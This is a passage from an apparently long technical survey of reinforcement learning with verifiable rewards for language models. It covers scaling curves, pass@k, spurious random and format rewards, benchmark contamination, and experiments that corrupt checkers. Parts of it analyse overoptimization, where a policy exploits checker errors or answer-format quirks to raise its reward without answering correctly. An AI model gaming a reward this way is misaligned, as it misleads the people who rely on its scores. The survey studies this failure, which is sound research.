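where R₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the amount of computing at which the policy has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

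With R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.7, C_mid = 10 and B = 1, accuracy is 0.45 at C = 10, 0.60 at C = 40 and 0.67 at C = 160. The first quadrupling of compute adds 0.15, the second adds 0.07, and a third, to C = 640, would add 0.02.

Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 math problems. Every 100 steps, the policy answered each of 1,000 problems held out of training from this set 16 times, and an automatic checker scored the answers.

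The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 steps. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half, leaving out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when accuracy climbs almost in a straight line. The fitted ceiling was 64.5 percent. In the second half, accuracy followed the prediction closely and flattened near 65 percent. The researchers also trained Llama-4 Scout, a much larger model from Meta. A fit to its first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted its pass rate up to 45,000 GPU-hours. Scout's ceiling was higher, at 71 percent.

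This success depended on the choice of formula. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the same half of the long run, it gave a ceiling of 100 percent. When they started the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead of 1,500, the power law's ceiling fell to 74 percent, while the saturating curve's stayed at 64.5 percent.

The ceiling also rose when the checker stayed the same. Higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 percent in one comparison, and allowing longer responses raised it from 61 to 64.5 percent in another. Repeated checker mistakes can cause a plateau, as the filter model predicts, but so can rounding errors and short responses, so we cannot conclude from a plateau alone that the checker is at fault.

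These smooth curves come from ScaleRL, a recipe the researchers designed to be stable. They tried many variants and kept the settings that held up in longer runs or raised the ceiling on accuracy. Their version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. The law therefore describes training that already avoids several kinds of failure.

### Other models and longer runs

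The saturating curve is almost straight near its midpoint when we plot accuracy against the logarithm of compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses a log-linear law of this kind to approximate training that has not yet saturated. In the worked example, the line through the midpoint has a slope of (A − R₀)B/4, or 0.125 per unit of ln C. It predicts an accuracy of 0.62 at C = 40, close to the true 0.60, but at C = 160 it predicts 0.80, which is above the ceiling.

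In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two laws on Qwen3-14B. They trained one copy on 48,000 math problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to benchmark scores up to step 200, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

Up to step 200, the laws were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the math-only policy stayed closer to the straight line, while the policy trained on math and code mostly leveled off as the saturating curve predicted. Predictions stayed accurate to the end for the math benchmarks but were less reliable for LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and ACPBench, a planning benchmark.

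Runs of this length provide little evidence about the eventual ceiling. For the policy trained on math and code, Cheng and colleagues fitted the same LiveCodeBench scores and got a ceiling of 48.5 percent when they measured compute in GPU-hours but 38 percent when they measured it in training steps. They also proved, in a simplified model of training, that both laws must fit well over a narrow enough range, so we would expect a close fit to a short run whatever the eventual ceiling.

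Model size changes the speed of learning but not the general shape. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 math problems, using a pass/fail reward. They measured the error rate L, the share of wrong answers, on 500 held-out problems and fitted

log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

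where N is the number of parameters. If k were 0.1, each doubling of compute would reduce the error rate by about 7 percent. Larger models have a larger k, but the advantage shrinks as k approaches K_max. Fits to models of up to 32 billion parameters predicted how efficiently the 72-billion-parameter model would learn, and the same formula fitted Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion.

Taken literally, this law implies that the error rate eventually falls to zero. The largest Qwen model reached only about 59 percent accuracy on the held-out problems, so the data do not test that prediction. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first half of their long run that made the same prediction, and the second half contradicted it. The law of Tan and colleagues is best understood as describing the period when accuracy is still rising fast.

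Laboratories have kept increasing this kind of training but publish much less about the results. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on an older type of chip, or 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. That run took more steps than theirs. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok-3 to Grok-4. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta claimed in its April 2026 announcement of its Muse Spark model that training scores grew log-linearly with the number of steps. The spending suggests that laboratories found longer training worthwhile, but neither spending nor training scores measure the true reward.

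### What a rising curve leaves open

The formula of Khatri and colleagues cannot predict a fall in accuracy when A is greater than R₀ and B is positive, because R then increases with C at every value of C. If accuracy in some run would start to fall at ten times the compute anyone has used, a fit to the existing data would still give a rising curve and a ceiling. The measurements are direct evidence that accuracy did not fall during the run, but the formula adds no evidence about what happens later.

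The successful predictions also extend only to between two and three times the compute used for fitting. In the example based on Gao and colleagues' formula, the peak could lie much further out.

A more serious limitation is that the pass rate comes from the same kind of checker as the reward. Suppose the worked example's figures of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.67 are pass rates, and that the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows from 5 to 10 to 25 percent. True accuracy then rises from about 0.43 to 0.54 and falls to about 0.50, while the saturating curve fits the pass rates perfectly. These shares are invented, but the published curves could not rule them out without another measure of correctness.

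Such a gap is more plausible for some tasks than for others. In Khatri and colleagues' long training run, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose along with the pass rate on held-out problems. AIME problems come from outside the training set, and their answers are easy to check reliably. The researchers also removed AIME and MATH-500 problems from the worked solutions they used before reinforcement learning. This reduces the risk of contamination, where test problems appear in earlier training data, but the model may still have seen some of them in pretraining. For math with short answers, the rising curves are good evidence that the model solves more problems correctly.

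The evidence for code is weaker than for math because gaps in unit tests can inflate both the reward and the benchmark score. When Khatri and colleagues trained on math and code together, they found equally smooth curves for both, but their code scores came from unit tests. Cheng and colleagues set the coding reward to the share of ten tests that a program passed.

### New ability or more reliable use of old ability

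Even when every accepted answer is correct, a rising pass rate may mean either that the policy has learned to solve new kinds of problem or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these explanations using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers passes. If the policy solves a problem with probability p at each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

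Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30 percent of attempts and a harder one in 2 percent, and training changes these rates to 90 percent and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16 to 45 percent, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100 percent to 50 percent, because the base model would almost certainly solve the harder problem at least once in 256 attempts, while the trained model never solves it.

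Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossing in Qwen and Llama models. Trained models did better at k = 1, but on the math benchmarks their base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128. Longer training raised pass@1 and lowered pass@256. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes good reasoning more frequent without adding new kinds, based on these results and on the probabilities that base models assigned to the trained models' reasoning.

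With hundreds of attempts, a model may reach the right number by luck, and the answer checker does not assess its reasoning. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, excluding one unclear case for the base model. Such checks of reasoning are rare, but these samples are much too small to show whether training made valid reasoning less common.

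One reply is that longer training changes the result. In the 2025 ProRL project, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. According to Khatri and colleagues, ProRL found that this produced new solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. They note that the project used several measures to stabilize training, including a KL penalty, policy resets and controls on the randomness of responses. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) gives a theoretical account in which early training concentrates on answers that already work and may narrow the range of solvable problems, while prolonged training encourages exploration and can widen it.

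Longer training alone does not guarantee this widening. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over one set of math problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. ProRL's broader mix of tasks or its resets may explain why its results differed.

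Their explanation starts from the eight rollouts the policy writes for each problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate pass@256 is within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256 but can make the policy's responses less varied. The argument is slightly too strong, because one success may be luck. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5 percent produces at least one success in eight attempts about 4 percent of the time, and its pass@256 is only 72 percent.

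When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. They gave wrong answers a reward of −1, whereas under GRPO eight failures would have produced no update. Ordinary training also made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolved, so the total fell.

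Gains are clearer where the base model almost always fails. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images solved fewer than 1 percent of mazes that needed more than two steps or more than one turn. After RLVR, it could handle about six steps and solved about 10 percent of mazes with two turns. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern on BoxNet, a reasoning task where training Qwen3-14B on math raised its pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and its pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent.

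Small benchmarks give much less reliable results. Within 1,024 attempts, the same math-trained policy solved 25 of 30 AIME 2024 problems, while the base model solved 27. On AIME 2025, the policy solved 25 of 30 and the base model solved 23. Four problems account for these differences, and on three of them one model had no correct answers while the other had one to three in 1,024. This is too little evidence to show whether training increased or decreased the number of problems the model can solve.

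Pass@k also doesn't show whether a strategy is new. If the base model uses a working strategy once in 100,000 attempts, a sample of 1,024 has about a 1 percent chance of including it. If training raises that frequency to 1 in 100, the problem will almost certainly look newly solved, even though the model is only using an existing strategy more often. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing the frequencies of a fixed set of strategies can either raise or lower pass@k. In practice, making a one-in-100,000 solution common may be as useful as discovering it, so part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability.

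A language model sorted responses to 240 questions by method. The average number of methods per question, across up to 16 responses, fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7 percent of the trained policy's responses used a method that did not appear in the base model's 16 responses to the same question, so training also brought in some methods that had been rare or absent.

A lower pass@k does not necessarily mean that true reward fell. If people will use only the policy's first answer, the relevant measure is pass@1, which usually rose. If they can draw many answers and check them, the loss of variety makes them less likely to find a correct one. Checker error is not needed to explain the lower pass@k. In the filter model, training with a perfect checker raises the chance of a correct answer on every problem that the base model can solve, so pass@k could not fall. The observed falls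 therefore seem to come from limited sampling and from updates on one problem affecting others.

### Declines that have other causes

Performance can deteriorate in long training runs because of instability, overfitting or less varied outputs, as well as checker errors. Comparing the checker's scores on training problems with its scores on new problems helps to distinguish these causes.

| Cause | Checker's score on training problems | Same checker on new problems | What would help identify it |
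|---|---|---|---|
| Instability | Falls | Falls | More responses exceed the length limit, or training diverges |
| Overfitting | Rises | Levels off or falls | The decline eases when training repeats problems less often |
| Lost diversity | Rises | Pass@1 holds, pass@k falls | Responses to the same problem become more alike |
| Checker error | Rises | Can keep rising | A better checker rejects responses that passed |

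Instability is the easiest problem to recognize. Khatri and colleagues found that when 10 to 15 percent of responses ran past the length limit, performance typically got worse and did not recover without intervention. In stable runs of the 8-billion-parameter model, the share stayed below 5 percent for most of training. GSPO, one of the algorithms they tested, also diverged suddenly in several runs. Restarting from an earlier saved copy worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for the Scout model. In these cases the checker's score fell, whereas in overoptimization it keeps rising.

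Overfitting is easy to mistake for overoptimization because it also widens the gap between training reward and benchmark accuracy. In the study by Chen and colleagues, success on training problems rose from 68.7 to 77.1 percent between the 5th and 20th passes, while accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at around 72 percent. Tan and colleagues varied the amount of repetition while holding the total amount of training data fixed. Using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but using it 100 times caused clear overfitting. Scoring the responses to the training problems with a better checker would distinguish overfitting from overoptimization, because an overfitted policy answers most of those problems correctly, while a policy that exploits the checker gets many of them wrong.

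Training on one subject can also worsen performance on another. In Tan and colleagues' study, larger models got worse at logic puzzles as they trained on math. In Cheng and colleagues' study, math training lowered Qwen3-14B's score from 66.2 to 59.6 percent on a test of following instructions and from 30.9 to 22.7 percent on a test of tool use. The reward did not cover those tasks, so the model could get worse at them even if the math checker made no mistakes.

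Published results do not always show why accuracy on a problem falls after training. On one CodeContests problem, the base model wrote a correct program in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training on math and code, every program the policy wrote ran out of time. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training had shifted the policy away from an efficient sorting method. But their reward gave partial credit for each test passed, so slow programs may also have earned some reward on small inputs. Deciding between these explanations would require examining the programs that earned reward during training.

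## Gains from random, wrong and format-only rewards

To test whether RLVR raises accuracy by teaching the policy which answers are correct, researchers can replace the checker with a spurious reward, one that carries no information about correctness. A coin toss, for example, rewards correct and wrong answers equally often, so its Youden's J is zero, and Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that the policy will drift without improving.

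Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported a very different result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialized for mathematics. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps under several pass/fail rewards. Before training, it solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500 problems.

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
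| Incorrect | A specific wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

For the incorrect reward, the researchers kept only the training problems where the majority answer was wrong and rewarded responses that matched it, so correct answers were never rewarded. This made J negative, which in theory leads to collapse, yet the score rose almost as much as with the true reward.

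The gains shrank on newer problems. On AIME 2024, the random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for the true reward. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the training data of every model in the study, the true reward had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. A change of 4.5 points is little more than one of the benchmark's 30 problems.

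The gains also depended on the model. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight other models. Both general-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly improved with every non-random reward, and smaller models were less likely to benefit from random rewards. Llama and OLMo models (OLMo's training data is public) mostly stayed flat or got worse under spurious rewards. OLMo2-7B improved significantly only with the true reward.

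### How a coin toss can raise a score

GRPO compares each response's reward with the group average. When rewards are random, if most of the rewarded responses are correct, so are most of the unrewarded ones, and the updates cancel on average. The gains from random rewards therefore can't be explained by most of the rewarded responses being correct.

Shao and colleagues looked instead at GRPO's clipping rule. The algorithm usually makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. Let q be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the batch, and let A be the rollout's advantage. For each token, GRPO maximizes

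min(qA, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where the clip function limits q to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With random rewards, A is positive as often as it is negative, and the rule has the following effects.

1. While q stays within the range, upward and downward pushes cancel on average.
2. If q rises above 1 + ε, a positive advantage no longer has any effect but a negative one still does, so the average push is downward.
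3. If q falls below 1 − ε, only a positive advantage has an effect, so the average push is upward.
4. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a token that is already very likely can never reach the upper limit. Random updates can push it up without triggering the downward correction.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with ε = 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.85 cannot reach its upper limit of 1.02, but it is pushed back up if it falls below 0.68. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can cross either. A token with a probability of 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024, so even a small random increase triggers a correction. Over many batches, this asymmetry favours what the model was already likely to write.

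Strengthening an existing habit raises accuracy only if the habit works better than the alternatives. Before training, 65 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500 contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it predicted the output itself. It was right 60.9 percent of the time with code and 28.0 percent without it. Random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6 percent. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this change would have added about 10 points to overall accuracy, roughly half of the measured gain. The actual contribution may be larger, because the problems on which the model switched from prose to code were not a random sample. Its accuracy on those problems rose from 23.9 to 69.0 percent.

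The best evidence that this habit matters is that the untrained model's accuracy rose from 49.4 to 64.4 percent when it had to begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python". The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. Training that increases the use of code would therefore help the first model and harm the second, even if the reward contained no information.

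Code cannot explain all of the gains. When Shao and colleagues gave no reward to responses containing the word "python", the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500 and smaller gains on harder benchmarks. Unlike a random reward, the incorrect reward depends on the response. They suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward reinforced mostly sound reasoning. To earn this reward, the policy also had to end its response with an answer that the checker could read.

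To test the clipping explanation, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the code, and they tried two changes to the batch sizes that limited the policy to one update per batch, which keeps q at 1. None of these runs reproduced the steady rise in code use and accuracy within 650 steps. However, training without clipping was very unstable, and some random seeds reached high accuracy by chance. In June 2025, they left the exact mechanism open. In their February 2026 revision, they presented clipping as the explanation and wrote that gains from random rewards do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

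### Memorized test problems

Wu and colleagues proposed that the benchmark problems were in Qwen2.5's training data. They prompted models with the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6 percent. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On LiveMathBench, a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, neither model completed any problem exactly.

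This is strong evidence of contamination in MATH-500. The test also fits the AIME results, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20 percent of the AIME 2024 problems and none from AIME 2025. But a model that has memorized a benchmark could still improve on it for other reasons, so the researchers also needed to show that spurious rewards fail on problems the model cannot have seen.

They generated arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps and trained on sets of 5-step and 10-step problems, using 700 problems for training and 300 for validation in each set. One 5-step problem has the answer 8586.00036544592. Since the policy would almost never match such an answer exactly, they replaced the pass/fail reward with

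r = 1 − 0.5·min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5·min(|a − b|/|b|, 1)

where a is the policy's answer and b is the correct one. (The actual formula also adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero.)

With this reward, the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random or incorrect rewards, the score was unstable and at best slightly higher than before training, and the small gains faded as the problems got longer. When the researchers inverted the reward so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct answers 0, the score quickly collapsed.

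Wu and colleagues concluded that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination rather than strong mathematical ability. Their experiment does not fully separate the two explanations, because long decimal arithmetic is a different kind of problem from those in MATH-500, as well as being new to the model. A habit that helps with competition problems, such as writing out code, may not help a model that has to do every calculation itself. The graded reward also gives an answer to the problem above a score of 0.49 even when it is wrong by 100, so a rising score shows that answers are getting closer but not necessarily that more of them are correct.

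Part of the gain may come from recovering accuracy that a poor prompt had hidden. Wu and colleagues found that Alibaba's official chat template lowers the base model's accuracy on MATH-500, and that reinforcement learning mostly restored it to the level the model reaches without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the team that ran the original experiment, reports that one irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 percent compared with Qwen's default prompt, close to the gain from 300 steps of training with random rewards.

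### Confidence and model strength

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disputed both the clipping and the contamination explanations. They derived an upper limit on how much clipping can add to an update under random rewards and concluded that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. They argue that it instead lowers entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. For example, a policy that chooses code 65 percent of the time and prose 35 percent has an entropy of 0.65 nats over that choice, which falls to 0.20 nats at 95 and 5 percent.

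A common approximation puts the change in entropy after one update at

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π(y), A)

where π(y) is the probability of response y and A is its advantage. Random rewards do not depend on the response, so the covariance is zero and entropy should stay constant. But Chen and colleagues saw it fall during training. The approximation leaves out clipping, and their corrected formula shows that clipping lowers entropy. They also found that lower entropy alone did not improve accuracy. This agrees with what Shao and colleagues found for code, since becoming more consistent helps only a model whose preferred approach is a good one.

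Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the model's strength. Random rewards do harm by reinforcing wrong answers, and a stronger model gives fewer wrong answers. In a group of eight rollouts, a coin toss rewards an average of two wrong answers if the model is right half the time, but only 0.4 if it is right 90 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model, and argue that contamination therefore cannot fully explain the gains.

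Their account explains why a strong model would suffer less under random rewards, but not why it would improve. Their experiments also relied mainly on MATH-500, and some used distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of other models. The low completion rates that Wu and colleagues measured for Llama3.1-8B do not show whether a distilled model was trained on the problems. Some researchers also question whether the gains are real. Chen and colleagues report that Oertell and colleagues found that random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes lowered performance, and that they attributed the published gains to details of the algorithms and the evaluations.

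### Searching the model for memorized answers

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorization inside the model. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, its perplexity fell on the answers to MATH-500 problems but rose on the full texts of problem and answer. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. Yan and colleagues interpret the Qwen pattern as a sign of a shortcut from the problem to a stored answer.

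To locate the shortcut, they copied activations from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much accuracy improved. Copying activations from the multilayer perceptrons, which transform each token's representation separately, helped more than copying those from the attention layers. Accuracy stayed high when they copied layers up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They propose that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of an answer and that later layers adapt to it. They could raise or lower accuracy on the benchmarks they considered contaminated by amplifying or weakening specific neurons in this part of the network.

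The intervention is good evidence that these neurons contribute to the gain. It is less certain that they retrieve memorized answers, because the researchers counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That would include questions the model solved by switching from prose to code. The researchers also treated Minerva as contaminated because accuracy on it changed so much, but in the completion test of Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the endings of only 0.37 percent of Minerva problems. Either that test misses some forms of memorization or something else caused the gain on Minerva.

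On LiveMathBench, the uncontaminated comparison, accuracy rose slightly, and largely on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Although Yan and colleagues argue that gains from spurious rewards come from memorization, they attribute this small gain to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

### Random rewards as a test of the model

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used problems they generated themselves, which rules out memorized answers. They compared two checkpoints, or saved copies, of OLMo-2-7B. The first came from the end of general pretraining and solved 2.5 percent of the test problems. The second came after another 5 billion tokens of training on higher-quality, more task-focused data and solved 13.5 percent.

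The researchers trained both checkpoints on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, 16 times for each combination.

| Source of the responses | Checkpoint trained | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.7 | 57.0% |

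The later checkpoint gained more regardless of which responses were used. Both checkpoints had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance, so Chen and colleagues' explanation cannot account for the difference. Something about the model being trained must also matter.

A further experiment replaced the math questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, one checkpoint's accuracy rose from 20.5 percent to 68.5 percent in its best run. Accuracy never rose above 23 percent when the whole prompt was random tokens. The instruction was apparently enough to make the model write in a mathematical style, which random updates could then strengthen.

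Mao and colleagues propose using random rewards to measure what a model can nearly do already. They prove that if rewards are independent of the responses, they give the policy no information about which answers are correct. Any improvement must then come from the model, the prompts and the algorithm. The proof also requires that no decision during training or selection depends on the correct answers. Choosing the best of 16 runs violates this requirement, because researchers need the correct answers to identify it. The best run's accuracy shows what random updates can occasionally reach, but the average gain across runs is a better measure of the effect of random rewards.

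The averages are also unstable. In another experiment with the same later checkpoint, the average gain was 26.8 points, mostly from four of the eight runs, which reached between 59 and 77.5 percent. Across twelve checkpoints from this stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. A single run with random rewards is therefore weak evidence in either direction. The results also complicate the earlier contrast between model families, because an OLMo model can respond strongly to random rewards at some points in its training.

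### Gains that come from the answer format

Training with a correct reward can also raise a score without improving the answers. Evaluation software usually uses an extractor, a program that finds the final answer in a response. If training teaches the model to put its answer where the extractor searches, the score rises even if the answers stay the same.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this effect in models that other researchers had trained on mathematics with correct rewards. When asked for a runner's average speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model gave the same answer but put the letter B in a box. An extractor that reads only boxes marked the base model wrong. On 500 science questions of this kind, measured accuracy rose by 30.6 points after training with such extractors, but by 9.8 points when the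 same responses were scored with Lyu's extractor, which reads answers in a box or in the text. Lyu calls the 20.8-point difference the format gain.

Across Lyu's 46 comparisons, format gains made up 82 percent of the total reported gain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 77 to 87 percent. Each comparison used one base model and its trained version, one benchmark, one prompt and one public extractor. The average reported gain was 22.5 points, compared with 4.0 points under Lyu's extractor. When language models replaced the extractor on a sample of the responses, the share was 77 percent.

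The 82 percent figure covers only four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, all from the SimpleRL project, and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics. Lyu included only comparisons with a clear reported gain and with responses that the new extractor could usually read. Including every comparison with a non-zero reported gain lowered the share to 75 percent. Lyu also chose the prompts and applied some extractors to benchmarks that the extractors' developers do not use them for, so the figure is not an estimate for published results.

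The share also varied with the extractor and the model, reaching 56 percent for an extractor that also reads letters in the text. It was only 2.1 percent for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with another method, because the base model already boxed nearly every answer when prompted to. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the base and trained models both boxed almost all their answers, so format gains were close to zero with extractors that read only boxes. Lyu's result therefore gives reason to doubt some claims that math training transfers to other subjects, but it does not imply that most of the gain in mathematics comes from formatting.

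### What a control has to rule out

Training with rewards assigned by coin toss can make the proxy reward and the true reward diverge in a different way from overoptimization. The proxy reward averages 50 percent whatever the policy does, yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21 points. A rise in accuracy shows that training changed the model, but not that the reward was informative, let alone that the proxy matched the true reward exactly.

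To measure what the reward contributed, researchers need to compare the run with others that lack its information.

| Other possible source of the gain | Control |
|---|---|
| The algorithm strengthens existing habits | Random rewards with the same settings, averaged over several seeds |
| The model learns where to put its answer | A format-only reward, and an extractor that reads answers in any position |
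| A poor prompt lowers the base model's score | The base model with a good prompt |
| The model has memorized the test problems | Benchmarks newer than the model, or freshly generated problems |
| One model family responds unusually | Models from several families |

In a 2025 essay on seven reinforcement learning papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if a paper claims training improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the base model with standard prompting, which requires no training.

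Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the true reward raised its MATH-500 score by only 7.7 points more than training it with random rewards. Similar scores can still result from different kinds of learning. Under the true reward, the model at first used more code, then gradually less as its reasoning in prose improved, whereas under random rewards its use of code kept rising.

Shao and colleagues tested two published methods that had performed well on Qwen models. One trains on the test problems and rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer, and the other trains on a single example. Both again produced large gains on Qwen but often none on other model families. Showing only that a weak reward helps Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 is therefore not enough to show that the reward contains useful information.

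These controls do not refute the claim that correct rewards teach models something that random rewards do not. The clearest evidence for that claim comes from the OLMo-2 checkpoint that Mao and colleagues took from the end of pretraining. On generated problems, correct rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5 percent, while random rewards added 4.3 points. Spurious gains also do not easily explain the scaling curves for math. Accuracy in those runs rose for thousands of steps, including in a Llama model, while most of the spurious rewards that Shao and colleagues tested had large effects within the first 50 steps. Only a random-reward run with the same settings could show how much of the early rise depended on correct rewards.

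A reward that clearly outperforms a random one may still be far from exact, like the checker in the filter example, which capped accuracy at about 70 percent. The random baseline also matters when researchers deliberately add errors to a perfect checker. If they flip half of its rewards at random, the rewards become random, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B could still gain about 21 points on MATH-500. Without that baseline, they might conclude that training tolerates errors when the reward contributed nothing.

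## Experiments that put known errors into a perfect checker

In most training runs, researchers cannot tell how many accepted answers were wrong, because they have no better standard than the checker itself. Experiments with planted errors avoid this problem. Researchers choose a task with a perfect or nearly perfect checker, corrupt the checker's verdicts in a known way, and train a policy on the corrupted rewards. They then score the policy with the original checker, using it as Gao and colleagues used their gold model, to track the true reward alongside the proxy. Rad and colleagues tested their equation this way by flipping verdicts at random. Later studies varied the pattern of the errors as well as the rate.

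### Random flips and wrong answer keys

Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Lv and colleagues that suggests RLVR tolerates a lot of random error. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40 percent of questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned 1 and correct answers earned 0. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent with clean rewards. This gain probably came from the signal that remained in the rewards. Random rewards can raise MATH-500 scores in a related Qwen model, but in this experiment the policy failed to learn when Lv and colleagues flipped 50 percent, which leaves no information in the reward. Llama-3.1-8B was less tolerant and collapsed at 30 percent flips, where J is 0.4 and theory predicts only slower learning.

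Flipping every reward in a group is a fairly mild error, as Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, show. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and evaluated it on 90 others. If a flip reverses the rewards of all rollouts for a prompt, every advantage A in the group changes sign. When this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

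(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

At p = 0.1, the average update keeps its direction and 80 percent of its size, leaving clipping aside.

Flipping rewards one rollout at a time disturbs GRPO more than flipping them for a whole group. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct and the reward is pass/fail. With a perfect checker, or with the whole group flipped, all eight rewards are equal and the group produces no update. If only one reward is flipped, that correct rollout gets an advantage of −2.65. At a flip rate of 10 percent, 57 percent of such groups contain at least one flip. As the policy improves, more groups are entirely correct, so more of the updates are pure noise.

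The results fit this account. At a 10 percent rate, the best validation reward was 0.891 with whole-group flips and 0.864 with single-rollout flips, compared with 0.900 for clean training. The order was the same for GLM4 9B. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs per setting. With whole-group flips, late scores for Qwen3 8B stayed within 1 point of clean training up to a rate of 20 percent and within about 2 points at 30 percent. The 95 percent interval for the difference at 20 percent runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and Plesner and colleagues say their results do not establish a general tolerance threshold.

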